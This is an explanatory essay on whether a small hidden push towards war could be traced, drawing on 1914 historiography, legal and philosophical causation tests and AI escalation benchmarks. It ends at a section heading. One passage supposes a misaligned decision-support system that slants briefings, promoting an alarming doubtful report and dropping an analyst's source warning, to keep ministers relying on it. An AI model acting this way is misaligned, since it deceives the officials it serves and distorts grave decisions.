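# Diffuse causes of war and the deniability of small covert contributions, including those of AI systems

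## What is the claim that a small push towards war could never be traced?

Large wars rarely have a single cause. Rivalries, alliances, arms programmes, domestic politics and the choices of a few dozen officials all contribute, and scholars may agree on nearly every event that led to a war while disagreeing about which ones mattered. The standard example is the First World War, whose origins historians still dispute after a century of research in open archives. Some people conclude that if nobody can settle what caused that war, nobody would ever catch a government that secretly gave a future crisis a small push towards war. On this view, the same would hold for a push that came through an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether or not anyone had ordered it.

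### The July Crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and on 5 and 6 July its envoy, Count Hoyos, obtained a promise of unconditional German support in Berlin, which historians call the "blank cheque". As the historian Annika Mombauer recounts in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, ministers in Vienna agreed on 7 July to provoke a war with Serbia with an ultimatum, and on 14 July they settled terms they meant Serbia to refuse. They held the ultimatum back until 23 July, when the French president had just left Russia, Serbia's likely protector, after a state visit. Serbia had forty-eight hours to answer. On 25 July it accepted almost every demand, but the Austro-Hungarian minister still left Belgrade. Russia began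 preparing for war on 26 July, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and the tsar ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, entered Luxembourg on 2 August, declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain, whose cabinet had been divided until then, declared war on Germany the same day.

### Causes, triggers and deniable acts

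Mombauer calls the assassination the trigger of the war. A trigger is an event that turns standing tension into a crisis. An underlying cause is a long-standing condition that makes war more likely, such as a rivalry or an alliance system. The political scientists Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that many of the proposed underlying causes had been in place for years. Europe had come through crises in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 without a war among the great powers, so a good account has to explain the earlier years of peace as well as the outbreak in 1914.

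A small covert contribution is a hidden act that shifts the chance of war in a crisis but is not enough to start one alone. It might be a forged document, a slanted briefing or a doctored translation. The killing in Sarajevo was too public to count, but the role of Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of Serbian military intelligence, was hidden. He was behind the plot, without his government's approval, and Vienna had very little evidence when it accused Serbia in July 1914.

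Cold War strategists worried about a similar danger they called catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* explains that the name comes from chemistry, because a catalyst comes out of the reaction unscathed. Unlike a catalytic actor, who sets the war in motion, an actor who makes a small covert contribution only nudges a crisis that others have already made.

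Such an author will usually want deniability, the ability to disclaim the act. Deniability is plausible when other people can believe the denial. The phrase "plausible deniability" comes from American practice. NSC 10/2, a directive of 18 June 1948 reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, required the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to plan its operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were discovered. A later statute, quoted in the CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered*, defines covert action as activity abroad in which the American role is "not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

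*Grey is the new black*, by the intelligence historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018), bases its account of covert action on the difference between apparent and acknowledged sponsorship. Everyone may know who sponsored an operation while the sponsor goes on denying it, as in the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. The denial may be meant for a foreign government, or for a legislature at home that wants to know what the president approved. Most definitions also leave open how long the secret has to last. Deniability therefore comes in degrees, and a government can maintain an official denial long after investigators have identified it as the sponsor.

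### Four findings

Tracing a small covert contribution to war can mean establishing any of four things: that a hidden act took place (detection), who carried it out or ordered it (attribution), what they meant to bring about (intent), or how much the act mattered to the outcome compared with the other causes (causal weight).

An invented case shows how these differ. Two neighbours, Norland and Sudland, have massed troops along a disputed border. On the fourth night, Norland's cabinet receives a report that Sudland's general staff has ordered an attack at dawn. Norland strikes first, and a long war follows. The report was a forgery that a third country's intelligence service had passed to Norland through a courier. After the war, Norland's parliament appoints a commission of inquiry, and what the commission can establish depends on which papers and witnesses survive.

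| What the commission has | Detection | Attribution | Intent | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet minutes in which two ministers change their votes on reading the report, which everyone still takes to be genuine | No | No | No | Yes |
| Proof that the signature is false; the courier has vanished and the minutes have burned | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proof that the signature is false, and the minutes; the courier has vanished | Yes | No | No | Yes |
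| A defector who names the foreign service but never saw its orders; the minutes have burned | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A defector with a written order to bring about a war, and minutes in which the cabinet votes to attack before the report arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: close to none |

It is easy to read too much intent into a forged attack order. The foreign service may have hoped only to frighten Norland into signing a defence treaty, not to start a war. A commission can also name the wrong culprit, which may be worse than naming none. The Modern War Institute describes a scenario in which a non-state group deceives two nuclear powers so that each blames the other for the same operation and one of them strikes.

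A case similar to the forged report occurred in 2016, when a website, AWD News, reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then declared the story fictitious, and the incident went no further. The ministry could recognise the story as false fairly easily because it knew what threats it had made, but it could not tell from this who had invented the story or why.

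### The argument, step by step

The claim that a small push could never be traced rests on a chain of four steps.

1. Large wars have many causes.
2. So nobody can show that any one small contribution was decisive.
3. So nobody would trace a small covert contribution.
4. So nobody can deter such contributions, punish them or learn from them.

Historians and political scientists study whether large wars have many causes by working from archives and comparing crises that ended in war with those that did not. Support is easy to find for 1914. Levy and Vasquez write of "extraordinary causal complexity", with structural pressures, rivalries, insecure regimes and idiosyncratic leaders all contributing. Even a bare chronology, the Open University's *The July Crisis*, has fifteen entries between Sarajevo and a general war. But generalising from 1914 is risky, because no other war between states has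 been studied so much, and some of its apparent complexity may come from that attention. Evidence from other wars would be needed to show that large wars in general have many causes.

Archives alone cannot show that a war with many causes had no small decisive one, because that inference depends on logic and probability. "Many causes" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a war needed several things at once, so that removing any of them, even a small one, would have kept the peace. Or it can mean that the war was over-determined, which in Levy and Vasquez's strict sense requires several sets of conditions, each sufficient for war, so that if a factor were removed from one set, another set would still lead to war. A small push could matter a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. The relevant measure is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the war would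 not have happened without the act, given that both happened. Anyone who claims that a small push could never be traced has to give some reason to think that nobody could estimate this probability, even roughly.

The third step moves from causal weight to detection and attribution. The invented commission could detect and attribute a forgery without any cabinet minutes, so the argument needs a reason why a push with little causal weight would also be impossible to trace. A defender could reply that inquiries usually start from something unexplained, and a war with a dozen good explanations leaves nothing unexplained, so nobody looks for a forger. But forgers have paymasters, couriers and files, which leave traces whether or not the forgery changed anything. The relevant evidence is the record of past secrets, including the false Soviet warning of May 1967 that Israel was massing troops against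 Syria, and, for AI, technical evidence about the records that systems leave behind. One exposed secret is enough to refute "never", but the number of exposed secrets does not show what share stayed hidden, and Cormac and Aldrich have no doubt that some operations have yet to surface.

Deterrence theory and law bear on the final step of the claim. The core of that step appears in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue that only the prospect of being caught deters a would-be aggressor. A country that attacked the United States with nuclear weapons could not expect to get away with it, because satellites detect launches and forensic work can identify nuclear material. They suggest that AI might change this by producing weapons whose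 origin is very hard to trace, or disinformation that hides the perpetrator.

The fourth step, however, needs separate arguments for deterrence, punishment and learning, because they may not all require the same findings. Deterrence depends on whether the author expects a large enough risk of exposure beforehand. Punishment ordinarily requires attribution, and often proof of intent as well. Learning might require only detection, since Norland's officials could learn to check signatures without ever discovering who forged the report.

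### Three ways an AI system could be the source

None of this requires an AI system that decides to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, attributes the danger of military escalation to the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond. In such a crisis, an AI system could contribute a small push towards war in three ways, and the four findings differ for each.

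A government or group may use the system on purpose. The foreign service in the invented case might have used a language model, an AI that produces text, to write the attack order in the general's style. The Modern War Institute describes a more elaborate version, in which a state hires hackers to make a deepfake, a convincing synthetic video, of a rival's commanders planning a first strike. The hackers then leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of the country the commanders seem to be threatening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, classifies such cases as malicious use. The AI system is a tool in these cases, so attribution and intent concern the people who used it, as they would with a human forger.

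The system may also pursue an aim that its operators did not give it, in which case researchers call it misaligned. Suppose Norland runs a decision-support system, software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for people who then decide. In training, the system learned to favour whatever keeps ministers relying on it. Alarming reports have that effect, so it puts a doubtful report at the top of the morning's summary and drops the analyst's warning about the source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes failures of AI systems themselves as malfunctions. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but a system can slant a summary while still under its operators' control.

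Attribution then requires finding out both which system produced the summary and which people should answer for it. Officials who deny having ordered any such thing are telling the truth. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect problems of observability, attribution and intervention where AI agents and humans interact in wartime. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and allow that AI monitoring could make failures easier to see. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would apply to a powerful system outside human control, since threats work on an adversary that perceives them, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour.

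The remaining possibility is a bias that nobody intended or has noticed. Norland's system might describe Sudland's troop movements in more alarming terms than Norland's own. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested language models for such bias using legally equivalent conflict scenarios that involved different countries. Each model had to classify the action legally, judge its severity, and then defend the aggressor and the target in turn. Every model treated equivalent cases unevenly. In an earlier test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models often recommended less escalatory action for countries such as China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. Three of those models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Qwen2 72B, also recommended significantly more escalatory action than the others.

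These are answers to test questions, some of them from models that are now well out of date, and an uneven answer is still far from influencing a minister's decision. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tries to close part of that gap by analogy with humanitarian work, where well-meant projects that ignore the local conflict have sometimes made it worse. The failures it documents in AI models include drawing false equivalences between atrocities, letting dehumanising language pass without comment, and presenting settled questions as open.

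An unnoticed bias fits the definition of a small covert contribution only loosely, because nobody intended or hid it, and so nobody has anything to deny. An investigator who examined the one summary that reached Norland's cabinet might find every sentence in it defensible. The investigator could detect the slant only by comparing many summaries with the names of the two countries swapped.

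## Why do historians still disagree about what caused the war of 1914?

Historians of 1914 disagree about what happened, what the decision-makers intended, how much each decision mattered, and who deserves the blame. The claim that a small covert push toward war would be untraceable draws much of its force from this long dispute, but only some of these disagreements would help whoever made the push stay hidden.

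### A century of verdicts

The dispute over who was to blame began before the fighting did. Each government wanted its people to believe that they were defending themselves, and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. In 1919 the victors gave their answer in Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, in which Germany accepted responsibility for the losses the Allies had suffered in a war "imposed upon them by the aggression of Germany and her allies". According to the historian William Mulligan's survey for 1914-1918-online, the American delegation inserted the article so that reparations, the payments Germany owed for war damage, would rest on law rather than on the right of the victor. The German foreign minister, Ulrich von Brockdorff-Rantzau, denounced it as the "war guilt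 clause", which turned a statement of legal liability into a charge against the nation's honour.

By the 1930s the charge against Germany had lost much of its support. *Guilt or Responsibility?*, Mombauer's 2015 review of books marking the war's centenary, describes a conciliatory consensus in that decade that blamed impersonal forces rather than German decision-makers. Pierre Renouvin, a French historian who had lost an arm in the war, disagreed and held the German and Austro-Hungarian leaders mainly responsible because they had been willing to risk a war. Luigi Albertini, an Italian former newspaper editor whose study came out during the Second World War, examined each decision of July 1914. He laid the final responsibility on the German military planners, whose mobilisation plans made war certain. But he also faulted Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, for misunderstanding the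 mobilisation plans, and Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, for not warning Germany more clearly that Britain was likely to fight.

In the early 1950s a commission of French and German historians recommended that school textbooks adopt the interwar view. Fritz Fischer, a professor in Hamburg, ended that agreement in 1961 with *Griff nach der Weltmacht*. He argued there and in later books that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from December 1912, and that they had caused their country's isolation themselves. His opponents, among them Gerhard Ritter, answered that many of his documents could be read differently. For instance, the Kaiser's notes in the margins of diplomatic papers might record a plan or only his anger at the time. By the 1980s, Mombauer writes, few historians accepted that the war was premeditated, but most agreed that Germany was more responsible for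 it than any other great power.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) broke up this agreement. Clark gave Serbia, Russia and France much larger roles in bringing about the war. He preferred to ask how the war came about, because asking why leads historians to look for culprits and remote causes. The German edition had sold 200,000 copies by April 2014. In a poll that January, only 19 per cent of Germans thought their country bore the main responsibility. Critics complained that Clark had left out much of the evidence of German scheming before the war. Thomas Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) was harder on Vienna and Berlin and much kinder to Grey. Max Hastings put the main blame on Germany, as Fischer had, while Sean McMeekin had already put it on Russia.

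Mombauer, one of the historians who still give Germany the largest share of the responsibility, nevertheless finds much agreement in these books. They no longer treat the war as inevitable. They explain it more by the choices of particular people than by alliances or arms races, and they accept that none of those people wanted a world war lasting several years. They disagree about whose choices mattered most.

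### Why 1914 and not earlier?

Explanations based on underlying causes have trouble explaining why the war began in 1914, because earlier crises passed without a general war. Mulligan, in *First World War*, counts 44 years of peace among the great powers before 1914. McMeekin, whom Mombauer quotes, points out that mass conscription and the arms race were no less advanced in 1908–09, when Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and humiliated Russia, or in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Austria-Hungary also had as much interest in weakening Serbia in 1912 and 1913 as in 1914.

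Levy and Mulligan's *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021) compares the July Crisis with the crises of 1905 to 1913 to find what was new in 1914. They argue that a central difference was the death of Franz Ferdinand, who had advocated peace.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow writes in his chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005), a volume of rival explanations, that Archduke Franz Ferdinand wanted more influence for Austria-Hungary in the Balkans but would not risk war with Russia to get it. He expected such a war to bring down the Austrian or Russian dynasty, or both. He also needed peace for the changes he meant to force on the empire once he inherited the throne. His views on defence carried almost as much weight in Vienna as the emperor's, and Austria-Hungary considered war with Serbia three times between December 1912 and October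 1913 and drew back each time.

Lebow borrows a thought experiment from the historian Samuel Williamson in which the assassins kill Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, and Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives. Vienna would still have had a provocation, but Potiorek's death would have weakened the war party, to which he belonged. Franz Ferdinand and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, would both have urged moderation, and the emperor would have had to listen because the two men agreed on almost nothing else. On this account, Hoyos would never have gone to Berlin for the blank cheque.

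If that is right, the assassination contributed to the war partly by removing a restraint. A covert contribution could do the same while attracting much less attention. A forged letter that got a cautious minister dismissed would not add to the tension between two countries, but it might still make war more likely in the next crisis.

However, the comparison with earlier crises cannot isolate the effect of the archduke's death, because other things had changed too. Serbia had doubled its territory and population in the Balkan Wars. Russian leaders had resolved after 1909 not to back down again. German generals expected that by 1916 or 1917 they would no longer be able to beat France and Russia one after the other. Each crisis also altered the next, so they are a poor substitute for repeated trials of one experiment. In his chapter of the Goertz and Levy volume, Levy thought a general war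 came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis probably most of all because Germany had a growing incentive for a preventive war, fought now for fear of a stronger enemy later.

### Sparks, streetcars and an unavoidable war

The assassination depended on a wrong turn. An attacker's grenade had missed the archduke that morning. Later, the lead car of his procession took the wrong street, his driver began to follow, and Potiorek told the driver to stop and back up. Princip was standing at that corner. If the cars had kept to their route, the archduke might well have left Sarajevo alive. Historians and political scientists disagree about what would have happened in Europe if he had, and their answers lead to very different conclusions about small contributions.

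Lebow argues that the war required three largely independent chains of causes to coincide. The first was Germany's fear of a war on two fronts. French loans had helped build Russian railways, which French leaders hoped would make Germany more cautious, but German generals concluded that they had better fight before the railways were finished. In the second, Austria-Hungary saw threats in the Balkans to its borders and to its hold on its own Slav subjects. In the third, defeat by Japan, humiliation over Bosnia and fear of revolution made Russia's leaders feel that they could not back down again. Lebow thinks that the three chains overlapped dangerously for about two years. By 1917, he argues, Germany would have had to replace its plan to overrun France first with a defensive one, which would have given its generals much less reason to strike early.

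Even during the overlap, war needed a trigger, and in Lebow's view very few events could have provided one. The assassination at Sarajevo removed the archduke, offended both emperors personally, and presented Vienna with a challenge it felt bound to answer by force. It let the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, win over the Social Democrats, who would not have backed an unprovoked attack. It also allowed him and the Kaiser to move towards war in small steps while telling themselves that others were responsible, and it may have changed the chancellor's mind about risking war. Lebow thinks all of these effects were probably necessary for war.

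On this account, the war depended on the timing of a few events, so a small hidden act that caused or prevented one of them could have decided whether war broke out. But if the account is right, such an act would also have been very hard to plan. An intelligence service that wanted a war in 1914 would have had to find a provocation with all of these effects and carry it out at the right time. The head of Serbian military intelligence, who was behind the actual plot, did not expect it to lead to war.

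Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but draws the opposite conclusion from the closing window. German leaders could see it closing too, and Levy argues that if the summer of 1914 had passed quietly, they would have found another opportunity to fight Russia before their military options ran out. If Levy is right, a small contribution would have brought the war forward without creating it. The timing would still matter, since a war in 1916 would have involved different armies and perhaps a different emperor in Vienna, but whoever made the contribution could say with some justification that the war was coming anyway.

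The usual analogy for Levy's side of the argument comes from the Vietnam War. In February 1965, after the Viet Cong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy urged President Johnson to begin the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Bundy later acknowledged that he had thought of such attacks as streetcars, because another would come along soon and any of them would do as a pretext. Lebow replies that another pretext does not always come, and that a crisis may cool before one does.

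William Thompson, another contributor to the Goertz and Levy volume, defends the streetcar view in a weaker form. Britain went to war with Spain in 1739 after a sea captain, Robert Jenkins, had displayed in Parliament the ear that he said Spanish coast guards had cut off. Thompson finds it hard to believe that Britain would have stayed out for good if Jenkins had kept his ear, because some British politicians wanted a larger share of the Caribbean and would have found another excuse. To show that Europe in 1914 was in a similar condition, he built an index from four measures:

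- how many rivalries had produced repeated clashes
- how far alliances had divided the great powers into blocs
- how far Britain had lost its economic lead
- how large a share of Europe's great-power armies belonged to the leading continental state

The average stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 from 1815 to the early 1890s, rose to about 0.45 for the next fifteen years, and reached 0.665 in 1910–13.

This is evidence that the powers had become more dangerous to one another, but it comes from one century with one world war at its end, and Thompson admits that it can support only a limited causal claim. He writes that without Sarajevo, something else "might have (not would have)" led to the same outcome. Lebow also objects to any such statistics, because a researcher who sorts crises by whether they ended in war will count a crisis under peace even if it lacked only a trigger for war, and nobody knows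 how many crises were like that.

The historian Paul Schroeder takes the position furthest from Lebow's. He asks what could have kept the peace, rather than what caused the war. In Goertz and Levy's summary of his chapter, the rules by which the great powers conducted their policies made it almost impossible for their leaders to do everything that peace required. If so, neither a small push towards war in July 1914 nor a small act of restraint would have made a difference.

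Schroeder's position is hard to reconcile with the recent agreement that the war was avoidable. Choosing between Lebow and Levy is harder, because the answer depends on what German leaders would have done in 1915 and 1916. A complete record of the assassination plot would not settle it. To judge whether a trigger was decisive, an investigator has to know what other triggers were coming and how long the crisis would have stayed dangerous without one.

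### Disagreements about facts, weight and blame

Historians of 1914 often reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian who gives the Central Powers (Germany and Austria-Hungary) the main responsibility, agrees with McMeekin that fear drove the leaders in Berlin. They disagree about what that fear implies for Germany's responsibility. Several other disputes concern different kinds of question.

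| Episode | Common ground | Dispute | What is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's decision of 24–25 July to prepare a partial mobilisation | Russia took the decision before Austria-Hungary declared war | McMeekin says that no real option of partial mobilisation existed; Krumeich sees the decision as diplomacy backed by arms | Fact, and then intent |
| Grey's mediation proposals in late July | Grey made them, and they failed | Clark calls them half-hearted; Otte sees no reason to doubt that Grey meant them | Intent |
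| Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on 28 July | Vienna acted while proposals for mediation were still on the table | Mombauer thinks that it disabled diplomacy; McMeekin thinks that it only confirmed what everyone knew | Causal weight |
| German leaders' expectations | They knew that they might have to fight on two fronts | McMeekin says that they expected to lose; Mombauer points to evidence of confidence | Fact |

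Documents can settle, or nearly settle, the last of these disputes. A Bavarian envoy reported on 3 August 1914 that he shared the military's confidence in success, and the former head of the general staff's operations department later recalled that the army had awaited the war calmly. This evidence makes McMeekin's claim look weak. No letter could settle the dispute over the declaration of war, because that dispute depends on what would have happened if Vienna had waited.

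Judging blame is a separate difficulty from identifying causes. McMeekin ranks the powers partly by a moral rule, that sins of omission are lesser than sins of commission and that a reaction is not equivalent to the action that provoked it. Someone who rejects this rule will rank them differently on the same facts. Grey's silence may also have mattered a great deal without being much of a fault. Levy thinks an earlier and more explicit British warning might have kept the peace, but also that Grey faced a divided country and a strategic dilemma that gave such a warning serious drawbacks.

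Historians have disagreed for a century about how much weight to give each government's decisions, but hardly any of their disputes are about what was done or who did it. They agree that Berlin issued the blank cheque, that Russia mobilised and that Vienna declared war, and they agree on who took those decisions.

### How governments shaped the record

Governments deliberately created some of the disagreement about the facts. At the start of the war, the belligerents' foreign ministries rushed out collections of diplomatic documents, each meant to show that the other side had begun it. After the Kaiser's abdication, the new German government let Karl Kautsky, a socialist who had opposed the war, work on the Foreign Office's July 1914 papers. It soon reconsidered and appointed two other men to tone down his work.

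The German Foreign Office then set up a section to attack Article 231. As Mulligan recounts for 1914-1918-online, the ministry paid for journals and lecture tours, especially in the United States. It also funded the British historian William Dawson, who had blamed Prussian militarism during the war and now stressed the anarchy of the pre-war order. Other British historians also changed their views as relations with Germany improved, so Dawson might have reached the same conclusion without the money. Many historians needed no bribe because they already shared their foreign ministry's view of the war.

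Control over the documents mattered more than the subsidies. In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published more than forty volumes of diplomatic papers as *Die Grosse Politik der europäischen Kabinette*. The three editors left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing comments, and the collection contained falsified documents. Other governments followed with their own selections. In 1926 the French ambassador in Berlin warned his prime minister that France would lose the contest for world opinion if it did not publish too. Harold Temperley, who worked on the British series, remarked, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." The Soviet government chose papers that would discredit all the great powers. A German loan financed the Austrian series.

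Archives and private papers were mostly closed, so even sceptical historians had to work from these volumes. The editors could therefore distort readers' views of which causes mattered most without inventing anything. The German and French editors started their series in the 1870s, which encouraged readers to look for the war's origins in decades of rivalry and to pay less attention to the decisions of July 1914. They also published the papers of foreign ministries, which drew attention away from generals and business interests.

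Competition between governments also made the deception harder to sustain. Historians could often compare several countries' accounts of the same conversation, which might reveal a gap in one country's series. They now know about the missing comments and the falsified papers, and they study the German office that fought the war guilt clause as part of the history it tried to control. They cannot know how many other alterations have escaped notice. But the officials kept their editing secret only for a time, even though they had the resources of a state, exclusive access to the files and a strong motive.

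### Is 1914 typical?

The origins of the Second World War are far less disputed. Historians argue about appeasement and how Hitler's aims developed, but few doubt that Germany started the war in Europe by attacking Poland in September 1939, or that Hitler was the person who mattered most. That war also had many causes, but historians could still see that one outweighed the rest. Lebow lists a divided France, British and French reluctance to work with the Soviet Union, Mussolini's change of sides, Japan's attack on China and American isolationism. He doubts that Germany would have gone to war in less favourable circumstances.

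Historians do disagree about whether the Second World War would have happened without Hitler. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Goertz and Levy quote, thinks that if Hitler had become an artist, or had died in the trenches in 1918, the war would most probably never have happened. Others have held that Europe was heading for a second great war with or without him. This disagreement resembles the one about Sarajevo, but it doesn't call into question the main facts or who was mainly to blame.

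Disputes over a war's causes can also fade with time. Krumeich points out that historians were still contesting the causes of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 in the 1970s, but that the subject is no longer contentious. The war of 1870 had lost its political relevance, which the war of 1914 still has. Clark's book outraged many people in Serbia, where some consider Princip a national hero, while many German readers took it as an acquittal of Germany. Mombauer sees no prospect of the kind of agreement that now exists about 1870. The debate has therefore lasted partly because of what happened in the century after the war, including reparations, a second world war and arguments over Germany's place in Europe.

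More people's choices mattered in 1914 than in 1939. Leaders in at least five capitals could have stopped or redirected the crisis, and most of them were reacting to one another under time pressure. Lebow distinguishes this kind of crisis, in which a trigger changes how leaders see their choices, from one in which a leader is already looking for an excuse. In 1939 Hitler invented a pretext when Poland failed to provide one. If a third country had secretly forged a Polish provocation that August, it would have added very little to the chance of war. A forged Serbian provocation in 1913 might have mattered a great deal to a divided government in Vienna.

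## Can one small push's share in a war be worked out?

Anyone who says that a forged provocation would have mattered more in 1913 than in August 1939 is comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make such comparisons exact. Some methods give only a yes or a no, while others give a number that can change a great deal as an investigator learns more about the crisis.

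### The but-for test

Courts in Britain and the United States usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Historians apply the same test when they argue that war would not have broken out in 1914 without the assassination at Sarajevo. Goertz and Levy call such claims "necessary condition counterfactuals" and describe a weaker version, in which the outcome would have been very unlikely, rather than impossible, without the event. Lebow (2009) points out in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that nobody can run history again, so anyone who says that one event caused another has to imagine what would have happened without the first.

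The test is often hard to apply. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a defendant wrongfully destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman then falls overboard and drowns. To decide whether the defendant caused the death, a court would need to know whether anyone would have thought of the life preserver, thrown it in time and thrown it far enough. It would also have to choose what to imagine in place of the act, since heavy seas might have destroyed the life preserver anyway.

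The commission of inquiry in Norland, the invented country whose cabinet went to war after reading a forged attack order, would face the same choice. Without the forgery, the ministers might have met that night with no new report or with a genuine report of Sudland's troop movements, and they might have voted differently in each case.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. Timber in Scotland and the oxygen over England were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, but no historian would list them among its causes.

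For a small push, the greater difficulty is that the test can leave causes out. Suppose that two fires reach a house at the same moment, each large enough to burn it down. If one had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test neither fire caused the loss. Judges have found this result absurd. The test would likewise imply that a war with several sufficient causes had no cause at all.

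### A necessary part of a sufficient set

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed an account in which a cause need not be necessary for its effect. His example is a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place to put it out. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the last two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

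Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In his notation, A is the short circuit, X stands for the other things that had to be present or absent with it, and Y stands for every other way in which the fire could have started. The fire breaks out if and only if "AX or Y" is true. To say that A caused the fire is then usually to claim four things:

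- A is a condition of this kind, or a stronger one.
- A was present.
- The rest of its set, X, was present too.
- No other sufficient set that lacked A was present.

The forged report in Norland could easily meet this definition. The rest of its set might include massed troops, a divided cabinet and an official who failed to check the signature. Mackie also points out that people can know A was a cause without being able to list everything in X or Y. Fire investigators can trace how a particular house fire developed without a complete theory of house fires. So the number of causes behind a war does not in itself prevent people from identifying one of them.

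Mackie's account also helps explain why historians can disagree about causes when they agree about events. He argues that every causal question has a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause has to make a difference. Radiation, for example, cannot explain why one man developed skin cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. Similarly, a historian who asks why war came in 1914 and not during the crises just before it will look for something new that summer, while one who asks why Europe was more dangerous in 1914 than in 1880 can reasonably point to the alliances.

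Two fires that arrive together are still a problem for this analysis, because the fourth claim is false in that case. Mackie discusses a similar case, in which two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at once. His analysis counts neither bullet as the cause of death. He thinks this matches ordinary speech, since people hesitate over such cases, but he leaves readers free to adopt a rule that counts both. Legal theorists have adopted a rule that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that a cause be a necessary element of some sufficient set that was actually present. Under that rule, each fire is a cause.

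Mackie's own analysis deals more easily with a cause that had a substitute waiting. In his example, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had refused, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members instead. Mackie still counts what Smith and Jones did as the cause, because the others never acted. By this reasoning, the assassination at Sarajevo was a cause of the war even if, as in the streetcar view, another pretext would soon have appeared.

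Whether a small contribution was a cause can still be doubtful. Suppose one attacker gives a victim a fatal stab wound, another inflicts a lesser one, and the victim bleeds to death, mostly from the fatal wound. Under the but-for test, the lesser wound was not a cause. Many people feel that it was, and courts have decided such cases both ways. Even when these tests count a small push as a cause, they don't measure how much it contributed. The short circuit and the missing sprinkler, for example, are INUS conditions in exactly the same sense.

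### The probability of necessity

In *Probabilities of Causation*, the computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000) treat the but-for question as one of probability. They use the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the war would not have happened without the push, given that both happened.

Suppose that a crisis like Norland's has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, and that a forged report raises the chance to 12 per cent. Imagine a hundred such crises with a forged report in each. Twelve end in war, and ten of those would have done so anyway. The forgery therefore made the difference in two wars out of twelve. For an investigator who knows only that there was a forgery and then a war, the probability of necessity is about 17 per cent. If p₀ is the chance of war without the push and p₁ the chance with it, the general formula is

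probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

or the risk added divided by the total risk.

If such a war kills ten million people, raising its chance by two percentage points adds 200,000 deaths on average, even though the forger could fairly say that the war would probably have happened anyway. Nobody will observe that figure, because the crisis ends either with no war or with ten million dead.

The probability of necessity exceeds one half only if the push more than doubles the chance of war. In Norland's crisis, the forgery would have to raise the chance from 10 per cent to above 20 per cent before it was more likely than not that the war depended on it. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a criterion of legal responsibility.

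Two pushes that do the same expected harm can have very different probabilities of necessity, because that probability depends on the ratio between the risk of war with the push and the risk without it, while expected harm depends on the difference between those risks.

| Chance of war without the push | Chance of war with the push | Probability of necessity | Expected deaths added, if war kills ten million |
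|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 67% | 200,000 |
| 2% | 4% | 50% | 200,000 |
| 10% | 12% | 17% | 200,000 |
| 50% | 52% | 4% | 200,000 |

The excuse "it would have happened anyway" becomes more believable as the risk of war before the push rises, while the push's expected harm stays the same. Someone who wants to be able to use that excuse therefore has a reason to push in a crisis that is already very dangerous.

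### Two assumptions and a shortage of data

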